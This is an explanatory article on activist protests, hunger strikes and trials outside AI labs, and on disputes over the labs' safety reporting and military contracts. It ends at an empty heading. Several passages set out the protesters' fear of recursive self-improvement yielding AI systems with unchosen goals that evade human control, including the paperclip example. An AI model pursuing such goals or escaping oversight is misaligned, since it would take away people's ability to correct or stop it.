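# Protests and hunger strikes at the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

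## Who protests outside AI labs, and what do they fear?

Since May 2023, activists who want to pause or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence have demonstrated outside the companies that build it, mostly in San Francisco and London. They began with small, stationary, lawful pickets. Since then, some have blocked doors, and several hundred at a time have marched from one office to the next. A few have gone on hunger strike, first outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025, and again outside Anthropic from late November 2026. The protesters mainly fear that one of these companies will build a machine that people cannot control, and that everyone will die as a result.

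### The labs

Three companies, known in the field as labs, draw most of the protests. A lab here means any company that develops frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models that exist or are in training at a given time.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman, its chief executive, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It later took money from Microsoft and built a for-profit business. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued in 2024 over what he called a broken commitment and lost, as Fortune reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

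Anthropic, which makes Claude, dates from 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found it. They presented it from the start as a company that would make powerful models to learn how to make them safe.

Google DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research teams in 2023. Hassabis still runs it, and its main product is the Gemini family of models. Legg had discussed the dangers of superhuman machines in his doctoral thesis two years before he co-founded the company.

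People call the labs safety-focused partly because of these histories and partly because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. They agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Morgan (2026), in an essay on Stop AI for the magazine UnHerd, describes them as acknowledging that the risk is on a par with those two. This slightly overstates what they signed, since they named a priority and gave no probability. Still, it is unusual for three chief executives to sign such a statement, and protesters have been quoting the labs' leaders back at them ever since. Stop AI's notice for a picket in January 2025 used Altman's remark that the worst outcome could be "lights out for all of us".

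### The fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* quotes OpenAI's more demanding definition, AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means that AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human involvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines it as a loop in which a system improves itself and then uses the improved version to make further improvements, so that the gains compound. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to a crowd outside Anthropic in November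 2026 as a swarm of AIs that write code, run experiments, share the results and train new AIs.

Whether RSI has already begun depends on how strictly one reads "little or no human involvement". Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* treats it as something almost every frontier lab already does. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that the company might be capable of it by 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Both can be right, since the labs have automated parts of the work, while the protesters fear the point at which people are no longer involved in it. Anthropic conceded in its share prospectus that letting AI systems design their next generation unsupervised would not be safe.

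A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable frontier models. People could still use existing models, including those behind ChatGPT.

Protesters who fear that a race between labs will lead to a loss of control argue that no lab slows down because each expects a rival to reach AGI first if it does. This leaves less time to test models that are already hard to inspect. Katja Grace, one of the November demonstrators, told KTVU that "we can't tell what the AIs want". The protesters also expect labs that hand their research to such models to outpace labs that keep people in charge, so competition would push all of them towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Each generation of models would then come from an earlier one that people did not fully understand, and would arrive faster than they could check it. The protesters fear that this would eventually produce a system that outdoes people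 at planning, persuasion and programming, has goals nobody chose, and can no longer be stopped. Such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of people because that yields more paperclips.

Protesters differ widely in how confident they are in this argument. At the extreme, Stop AI put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), by one of the group's organisers, defends the number. It argues that no experiment or mathematical model can show in advance that an AGI will stay safe forever. It also argues that machines that maintain and copy themselves will, through a kind of natural selection among their parts, come to need conditions in which humans cannot live. The first argument shows only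 that safety is unproven, not that disaster is nearly certain. The 99% figure therefore depends on the second, which by the organiser's own account works "over a long enough period", and that could be ten years or ten thousand. The organiser thought that talk of AGI within a year made no sense, and admitted that the group's press release had produced its other figure, an expert estimate of 14 to 30%, by combining two surveys that should not be combined. A reader replied that only a fringe minority believed the 99% figure, even among people worried about AI, and that it would make the group easy to dismiss.

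Others expect the danger much sooner. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher and Stop AI member, told reporters in November 2025 that she saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. A student PauseAI volunteer, profiled in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* in October 2026, thinks it could happen within two years. The campaign around Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids giving dates. Its *March to Stop Superintelligence* claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die.

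The case for a pause can rest on much weaker claims than these. Stop AI members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. He puts the chance that the technology now in development could "wipe us out" at 20%. Someone who thought the risk was several times lower could still reasonably want the labs to stop while they look for a way to reduce it. The harder disagreements are over whether a pause is achievable and whether a lab that stopped alone would only let someone else take the lead.

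### The groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, Netherlands, in May 2023 to seek a halt to AGI development until effective regulation is in place. The name echoes a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked labs to pause training their most powerful models. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Goldman says the group's first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, but PauseAI's own list of protests includes one outside Google DeepMind in London four days earlier.

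Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation, and runs it from Berkeley. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. She vets volunteers, tightly controls the message, and talks about "democratic change through democratic means". PauseAI forbids violence and also non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking a door and accepting arrest.

Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, and Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of climate and abortion-rights protests, met through PauseAI and pressed for direct action. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They then launched Stop AI in 2024; a press release from Stop AI (2025) lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder. The group demands a permanent international ban on both AGI and superintelligence, so it disagrees with PauseAI about goals as well as tactics. Morgan compares its methods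 to those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups that block roads and buildings. Stop AI also holds lawful pickets.

The organiser's 2024 essay sets out the legal plan behind the blockades. Members would block OpenAI's entrance, returning each time they were released, until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent a greater harm. If they won, the organiser wrote, they might be free to keep blocking AI offices and data centres. That was optimistic, because one jury's acquittal does not bind other courts.

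Both main founders left in 2025. Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes, according to Morgan, while the group says it removed him. Kirchner left in November amid reports of threats against OpenAI, and then disappeared. Reichstadter has since returned to the group's events, and he had the megaphone when members blocked Anthropic's entrance on the day the company went public in November 2026.

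No AGI, which opposes AGI as its name suggests, is less prominent. A WIRED report, *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, lists it with Stop AI and PauseAI among the groups that had demonstrated at AI companies in the city. Kirchner has posted on X from an account named No AGI, so it and Stop AI were probably never clearly separate.

Stop the AI Race is a 2026 campaign that organises marches. Its leader is Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who had gone on hunger strike outside DeepMind the previous September. The one demand on its website, quoted in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race': Workers, students protest at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's US offices* (2026), is that the chief of every major lab publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. This conditional pledge is a much smaller demand on companies than Stop AI's. At a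 march in September 2026, the organisers also called for a global treaty, and marchers urged San Francisco to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

Protesters carried "Ban RSI" placards outside Anthropic on the day the company went public, at a rally where Coxon spoke in favor of a complete ban. Banning RSI is the narrowest of the protesters' demands, because labs could still train new models as long as people designed them. QuitGPT urges customers to give up ChatGPT, and its members joined the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026, which Futurism covered.

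### Stop AI at OpenAI's doors

The blockades began on 12 September 2024, when Stop AI members blocked the road in front of an OpenAI building in San Francisco. They blocked the entrance of another on 24 September and 21 October, by Stop AI's dates, and prosecutors charged Kirchner and Reichstadter. On 22 February 2025, with those charges pending, members ran a steel chain through the front door handles of OpenAI's headquarters, locked it and sat down. KQED noted that it was a Saturday and the offices were closed. Police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* (2026). They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. Kaufmyn, then 68, became the first member to stand trial in the city. She pleaded necessity and hoped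 to question Altman, but a court had already thrown out the subpoena, as Gazetteer SF reported in *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts, including trespass and interfering with a business. Her lawyer said that the judge then dismissed the business count on free-speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, though later press accounts still list it. She was sentenced to 14 days, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI. She went to jail in August. Democracy Now! (2026) introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

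### Mixed crowds

Many people at these protests have come for reasons other than fear of extinction. Some of the roughly 400 marchers in July 2026 complained about rents, job cuts and environmental damage, and carried "Stop slop" signs alongside the ones about racing off a cliff. In September, protesters objected to the electricity that data centres use. Kaufmyn and Reichstadter have spoken about AI in war as well as extinction. On the day of the February 2025 blockade, protesters also called for an investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

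Some protesters who fear extinction are uneasy alongside the other protesters. One person who marched in London wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that the event was mostly about disliking billionaire technology bosses, whatever its stated purpose, and was unsure about attending another if PauseAI co-organised it. The novelist Robin Sloan went to a march in July because its demand was so exact. He wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

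## What happened at the first pickets, in 2023 and 2024?

### Two men and a table

PauseAI's first picket outside a lab began on Friday 19 May 2023, at Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London. A local newspaper reporter found two people there: Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student, and Joseph Miller, a 23-year-old research engineer in AI. They had a banner and a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies. *Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023) reports that they stressed DeepMind was not their only target. Miller described a fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes smarter AI, which then makes smarter AI again. DeepMind gave the newspaper no comment.

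The organisers had hoped for more people, aiming for up to 30 (PauseAI, 2023). They planned to protest outside DeepMind for two hours on the Friday and three on the Monday evening. Over the weekend, volunteers would recruit outside a London conference for effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. The demand was a moratorium on AGI development. Suggested slogans included "Solve alignment first" (alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and "We killed off the Neanderthals; will AI kill us off?" Stewart planned a banner for two people to hold, but did not plan to print placards in bulk because he was short of time and unsure which message would work best.

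The San Francisco picket began a day later, at 1 pm on 20 May, outside OpenAI's headquarters. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) called it the first protest in history to address AI safety, although the London protest had already started. The organisers asked for an international summit on AI safety and for OpenAI to support a pause. They said they chose OpenAI because the company led the field with GPT-4, then its newest model, and had sped up AI development by letting other software plug into it. The tone was friendly, and the organisers said they had "a lot of respect" for the people who worked there. It is unclear how many protesters came or whether any stayed for all three days.

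On 23 May, Meindertsma's group, PauseAI, protested for 75 minutes outside Microsoft in Brussels. It chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but addressed its demands to governments, particularly the EU. It wanted them to hold a summit on AI risk and to pause AI development until they were ready for it.

In its list of protests, PauseAI marks two other events from 2023 as "not officially PauseAI". One was at University College London on 24 May, when Altman was in London and talked to protesters. The other was Holly Elmore's protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September. Meta was letting anyone download and run its models by releasing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a newsletter from an allied group, advertised the protest on the grounds that these releases put everyone's safety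 at risk.

### From the labs to Whitehall

After May 2023, PauseAI mostly protested at government buildings. In June and July its London volunteers gathered in Parliament Square, outside the government's Office for AI and twice outside the Foreign Office. At the Office for AI, PauseAI (2023) urged Britain to take the lead in pausing more powerful systems. PauseAI chose the Foreign Office because Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July and the council was about to discuss AI. PauseAI wanted it to halt the largest training runs, the long computations that produce new models. There were also protests at the UN building in New York, in Melbourne and in the Netherlands.

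PauseAI lists fifteen events between May 2023 and February 2024. It places only three at the labs, and none at Anthropic: the DeepMind picket, the first OpenAI picket, and a second one at OpenAI in February 2024, partly over the company's military work. The list covers only one group and gives no address for the San Francisco protest in October 2023, so a small picket at Anthropic could have gone unrecorded. PauseAI knew about Anthropic, because its Brussels notice named the company among Microsoft's rivals in the AI race. But PauseAI had very few volunteers, and it most likely went first to the company it thought was winning.

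PauseAI organised the next big effort, a set of protests in several countries on 21 October 2023, eleven days before the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Elmore announced seven locations in six countries, while the press release in PauseAI (2023) listed eight countries, including Israel and Germany. PauseAI expected the day to be by far the largest protest for an AI moratorium, though earlier ones had been small. In London, the protesters met in Parliament Square, and turnout was modest. The head of the British group later wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people before he began spending most of his time on organising, which was well after 2023.

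PauseAI asked policymakers that day to stop companies from building a superintelligence, with rules that would apply before training started. It asked politicians going to the summit to put safety ahead of economic growth. It asked much less of companies, saying that those whose leaders had signed statements about extinction should "be vocal about supporting a pause in principle" and say they would rather not build the technology if they had that option. This request was close to the conditional pledge that Trazzi's marchers demanded in 2026, but it did not ask a lab to commit to anything. PauseAI's press release quoted the government's representative for the summit, Matt Clifford, who had already said that pausing would be premature. On 1 November, PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park itself and called for an immediate ban on creating superintelligent AI.

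PauseAI's first goal had been a summit. PauseAI noted in *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* that Britain announced one just five weeks after the first protest. The timing is weak evidence that the protest led to the summit, because Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had already set up an AI taskforce and was talking about "guard rails" in the week that Foot wrote about the two men in King's Cross.

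### May 2024

On Monday 13 May 2024, about a week before the second summit opened in Seoul, PauseAI held another coordinated protest. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reports that it took place in thirteen countries. In London, some 20 people stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". The protesters' complaints had already broadened beyond safety. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, said in a speech that AI companies mistreated their workers and stole other people's work. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had lost work since ChatGPT came out, but said she came mainly because she feared what more advanced models might do.

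About a dozen people protested outside OpenAI in San Francisco on the morning of the day it launched GPT-4o, a faster version of GPT-4 that could also handle speech and video. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause in Risky 'Frontier'* describes signs that read "When in doubt, pause" and "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." OpenAI did not respond to the station's request for comment.

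The protesters demanded a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI also wanted the Seoul summit to set up an international AI safety agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024). The group wanted the pause to be global because it accepted that no company or country would give up its competitive advantage for long if others did not. It said its aim was to persuade the few ministers who would attend the summit. OpenAI's office in San Francisco was therefore a poor location for the group's main purpose, and the protesters there aimed their signs at the company's engineers instead. A lab's front door was still a good place to be photographed, and staff walked past it.

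### How a picket worked

In its guide to organising a protest, PauseAI tells volunteers to choose a relevant location, such as a company's headquarters or a ministry, and to put up a web page and a Facebook event. It also tells them to post about the protest on social media two weeks ahead and again the day before, send journalists a press release 24 to 48 hours ahead, and contact any local effective altruism or AI safety group. PauseAI offered to reimburse printing costs and to give small grants for anything more ambitious, such as a large prop.

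Meindertsma said in May 2023 that most PauseAI members had a background in AI safety or worked in tech. PauseAI encouraged them to mention this because people often dismissed their concerns as crazy, and it wanted volunteers to be "extra careful not to look crazy".

At the door, volunteers held signs, gave out leaflets and talked to anyone who stopped, including employees. PauseAI wrote in one leaflet that nobody had a serious plan to safeguard humanity, and answered common objections such as "AI wouldn't want to kill us." The guide recommends making signs with thick markers and few words, and avoiding swearing because newspapers often won't print it. For photographs, it recommends standing close together and cropping tightly to "make it feel more crowded". It also suggests that everyone go for a drink afterwards.

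Anyone joining a PauseAI protest agreed to a strict eight-point code of conduct covering nonviolence, respect, safety, inclusivity, solidarity, compliance with laws, responsibility and "action over doom". The first point rules out verbal as well as physical aggression, on the grounds that violence is the quickest way to undermine the message. Protesters also promise to obey the law, report anyone who breaks the code, avoid statements that might damage the movement's reputation, and follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. Blocking a doorway would break the code even if nobody got hurt, so the later split with Stop AI's founders was over a rule that PauseAI had put in writing. PauseAI's American branch, PauseAI US, went further, saying in a forum discussion of *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* that it vets signs, rejects any with imagery such as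 blood that might suggest violence, and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

### Why a dozen people seemed worth it

PauseAI's guide says that even a one-person protest can have a big impact, especially if the press covers it. The first week gives this some support. Two men with brownies got a long article in a local paper, which printed their arguments almost unchallenged, and Politico and Euronews covered the short protest in Brussels. But coverage was patchy. Two years later, *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* (Foot), published in the same local paper, pointed out that no other paper had reported the King's Cross picket.

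The second reason was recruitment. The organisers of the DeepMind picket wanted to build momentum for a movement and set a precedent for regular, perhaps weekly, protests. No weekly picket followed, at least according to PauseAI's list, which shows no return to DeepMind by February 2024. The guide also describes protests as a way for people with the same worry to meet, which matters when most of them know each other only online.

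The third reason was about what other people would think it normal to do. In *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, written the day before the October 2023 protest, Elmore argued that showing up in person communicates concern "in a way that humans instinctively understand", and that neither money nor intellectual support could replace it. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone, and then sees that nobody is protesting, may reasonably conclude that nobody really believes it. A dozen protesters weaken that inference a little, though they might also strengthen it if passers-by notice how few of them there are.

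### Doubts among safety insiders

People who worked on AI risk disagreed about whether the protests were wise. The fullest account of their doubts from the time is by a protester, Miller, who was one of the two men at the King's Cross picket. His post *The International PauseAI Protest*, published before the October 2023 protest, lists thirteen "crucial considerations", seven about a pause and six about protesting for one. Miller names no critics and settles few of the questions, so the replies below are mostly counter-considerations he listed beside each doubt.

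Some of the doubts concern the pause itself. If chips kept improving while labs stopped training, a lab could use the extra computing power to leap ahead suddenly when the pause ended, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. This is known as hardware overhang. A pause might also waste time if researchers need more capable models to learn how to make such models safe. Miller replied that calling for a pause could be useful even if a pause would not be, because the pressure might force companies to try harder on safety. He also acknowledged that even if a pause would be good, campaigning for one might make companies hostile to the whole subject.

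A second worry was that protests would turn AI safety into a partisan issue. The post raises the question of whether this would happen anyway. Others feared that protests would use up the goodwill that insiders needed to influence labs and governments quietly. Miller suggested in response that public demands might make moderate regulation easier to pass by widening the range of policies that politicians consider acceptable, but he admitted that they might instead make a pause look like an extremist idea.

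Another concern was the field's reputation. Many researchers wanted policymakers to see them as sober experts, and a picket with costumes would not help. Miller countered that a sceptic might ask why people who actually think we're going to die aren't protesting on the street. This is a fair point about sincerity, although a researcher who thought protests were counterproductive could be just as sincere and stay at home. The post also raises, but doesn't answer, the question of whether employers would discriminate against people who had protested.

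The post is much more hesitant than the guide, which says that peaceful protests do not backfire. It asks whether the research reliably shows that advocacy works at all. Miller was confident that the risk from AI was unacceptable, but not that a pause would reduce it. He wondered whether the protests were really about a pause or were a way to tell people how serious the danger was. On the second view, a picket could be worthwhile even if a pause turned out to be a mistake, but PauseAI would be demanding something that one of its organisers was not sure would help.

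## Do protests against a single lab decision work differently?

Some protesters have asked a lab to reverse or fix a single recent decision. This is a much smaller demand than a pause, and outsiders can often check whether the lab has complied. Of the three cases below, the largest move towards the critics' position came in 2026, but the lab announced it the day before the protest.

| | OpenAI, February 2024 | Google DeepMind, June 2025 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
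|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Dropped "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report | Agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems |
| Demand | End the Pentagon relationship and take no military clients | Define "deployment", set dates for safety reports, name outside testers | No single demand; slogans against surveillance and autonomous weapons |
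| Turnout | Dozens | Estimates from about 60 to 129 | Estimates from about 36 to 100 |
| Lab's answer | None reported | Said it was keeping its commitments | Changed the contract the day before; gave no comment on the protest |
| Afterwards | More military work | Named some testers, set no dates | Tighter surveillance terms, same weapons terms |

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy for ChatGPT and its other products banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing it. The new version told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and still ruled out weapons, but it dropped the words "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported.

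OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it was unclear whether the old wording allowed this work. Outside experts were suspicious. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told The Intercept that OpenAI had replaced a plain ban with an emphasis on flexibility and obeying the law, and that a lot of military activity is lawful. Lucy Suchman, who studies technology at Lancaster University, thought OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it avoided a narrowly defined category of weapons development.

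Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was already planning a general protest at OpenAI. When news of the company's military work broke, she made it her "small ask", the topical demand that gives journalists a reason to cover an event. She wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that the "big ask" is always a pause, and that most onlookers never learn about anything else. In its notice for the event, PauseAI (2024) demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients.

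Dozens of people from PauseAI and No AGI protested outside OpenAI's office on 12 February as employees were leaving work, and urged the engineers to quit, VentureBeat reported. Elmore told VentureBeat she would be delighted if OpenAI gave up its military work, but her broader complaint was that the company kept rewriting rules meant to restrain it. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* also describes AGI as the protesters' main concern.

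The notice also caused an argument because an early version accused OpenAI of changing its charter, the document that sets out the company's mission, when it had only changed its usage policy. Elmore wrote that she had confused the two words while drafting, then half convinced herself that OpenAI had done something much more serious. She spent hours correcting copies, added a note admitting the error, and told the protesters' group chat, but she couldn't reach people who had only seen a flyer.

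Mikhail Samin, who had attended the protest, thought this was not enough, and the dispute moved to the Effective Altruism Forum. Critics there pointed out that the new policy still banned using OpenAI's products to develop weapons or hurt people. The known Pentagon work was the cybersecurity project and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. The notice mentioned neither, so readers could easily assume that OpenAI had begun helping with combat. The critics added that the policy covered only OpenAI's public products, so even the old version would not have prevented a separate contract with the Pentagon. Elmore denied that she had meant to deceive people. She said the protest would have gone ahead anyway, but conceded that she had misjudged how a newcomer would read the notice.

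The critics were right about the notice. One sentence about the cybersecurity work would have fixed most of the problem, and the demand would still have made sense, since someone can object to all military clients without believing that this one is buying weapons. Even the corrected notice misquoted OpenAI's old policy as saying "high chance of causing harm" instead of "high risk of physical harm".

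The protesters were right to worry about OpenAI's direction, though. The company never restored the ban. In June 2025 it won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for uses such as data analysis and cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Eight months later it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", which is close to the standard Khlaaf had warned about.

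### Google's missing safety report

PauseAI documented its complaint against Google DeepMind much more carefully. Google had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Companies that signed promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (commitment 1). They also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks (commitment 8).

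On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model, available to the public without publishing anything about safety testing. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives a timeline of what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said that there was no report because the release was "experimental". On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) brought the omission to wider attention in Fortune magazine with *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google would not tell Fortune whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had been involved. On 16 April Google published a short safety report, known as a model card, which did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them.

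PauseAI concluded that Google had broken the eighth commitment outright and the first in spirit. Its judgment on the first seems about right, because "as appropriate" leaves a company a lot of discretion. The case on the eighth is stronger because a reporter had asked Google the question directly and Google hadn't answered, though the passage PauseAI quotes sets no deadline for an answer.

The protest took place on Monday 30 June 2025. PauseAI (2025) asked Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models, and to say for each release which government agencies and independent testers were involved and when. PauseAI's ultimate goal was still a moratorium, but it told supporters that for now it was asking Google only to keep promises it had already made.

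Joseph Miller, one of the two men at the 2023 picket in King's Cross, hosted the event. Protesters chanted as they marched through King's Cross to DeepMind's offices. PauseAI had predicted more than 100 people, and its registration page shows that 129 "went", though this is probably the number of sign-ups. Another account put the crowd at just over 60. PauseAI called it its biggest protest yet, which is plausible even at the lower figure, at least for Britain.

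Two months later, politicians repeated PauseAI's three requests almost exactly in PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to Hassabis that accused the company of failing to honour its Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, counted 60 signatories, including Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP. Signatories did not have to believe that AI might cause human extinction, which must have made the letter easier to sign.

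Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments. It also told Nolan that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, which answered a question it had avoided in April. A spokesperson separately named three of the testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said the company had given the institute the model only after releasing it on 25 March. These disclosures partly met the third request, but they covered only one model and came five months late. Google did not accept PauseAI's definition of deployment or offer a timetable. It had published a longer report in late June, but it had promised one in May, so the protest deserves little credit for that.

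Nolan noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Google was not obviously the worst offender, but DeepMind is based in London, so British politicians had more reason to write to it than to a company in California.

### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it wanted its contract to prohibit the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that can decide to strike without direct human oversight. On Friday 27 February, hours after the Trump administration called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply AI for classified systems. Altman had said publicly that he supported Anthropic's limits.

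OpenAI published some of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes, but it could not have them independently direct autonomous weapons where law or its own policy required human control, or use them for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that "private information" did not cover location and browsing data that the government could buy from brokers.

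Chalk messages appeared outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters the next evening. They included "Show the contract" and "Please don't help the government spy on Americans", according to Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* (2026). Another was "OpenAI is nothing without its values", a play on "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which employees had posted when the board sacked Altman in 2023.

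On Monday 2 March OpenAI announced new contract language under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The restriction now expressly covered personal data bought commercially. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed out the deal, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

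This was a real change to the terms, at least on paper. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room to argue about surveillance that the Pentagon describes as incidental. Axios reported that neither side had yet formally signed the new language.

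The protest took place on Tuesday 3 March. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* counted about three dozen people, Futurism's *Against the Machine* about 50, and Snappr News 50 to 75. *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (2026) estimated around 100. People may have come and gone, but the crowd was small by every count. Protesters chanted against a "robot war" and an "AI surveillance state", and chalked "Quit your job" on the pavement. Niki Dupuis, a San Francisco resident, told Local News Matters (2026) that nothing about the deal had convinced her that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not respond to Platformer's request for comment.

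### The QuitGPT boycott

The protesters gathered as part of QuitGPT, a ChatGPT boycott that began before the Pentagon deal but reached a much bigger audience because of it. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that activists launched it after learning that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The organisers also objected that the US immigration agency ICE used a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT, and Futurism quoted their claim that chatbots worsened people's mental health.

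The size of the boycott is hard to establish. TechRadar reported an early figure of more than 17,000 sign-ups. By 2 March, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*), and the claim soon rose to 2.5 million. The count included people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app, or simply shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so even if all 2.5 million had been users and had left, OpenAI would have lost fewer than three in every thousand.

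There was better evidence that some customers were angry. Snappr News reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped 295% in a day, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app for the first time. But we can't tell how many people left without knowing how many delete ChatGPT on a normal day. The organisers interviewed in *Raving Against the Machine* put the jump at almost 600%, and cited Altman's admission of a mistake as proof that public pressure works.

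### Why OpenAI changed the contract

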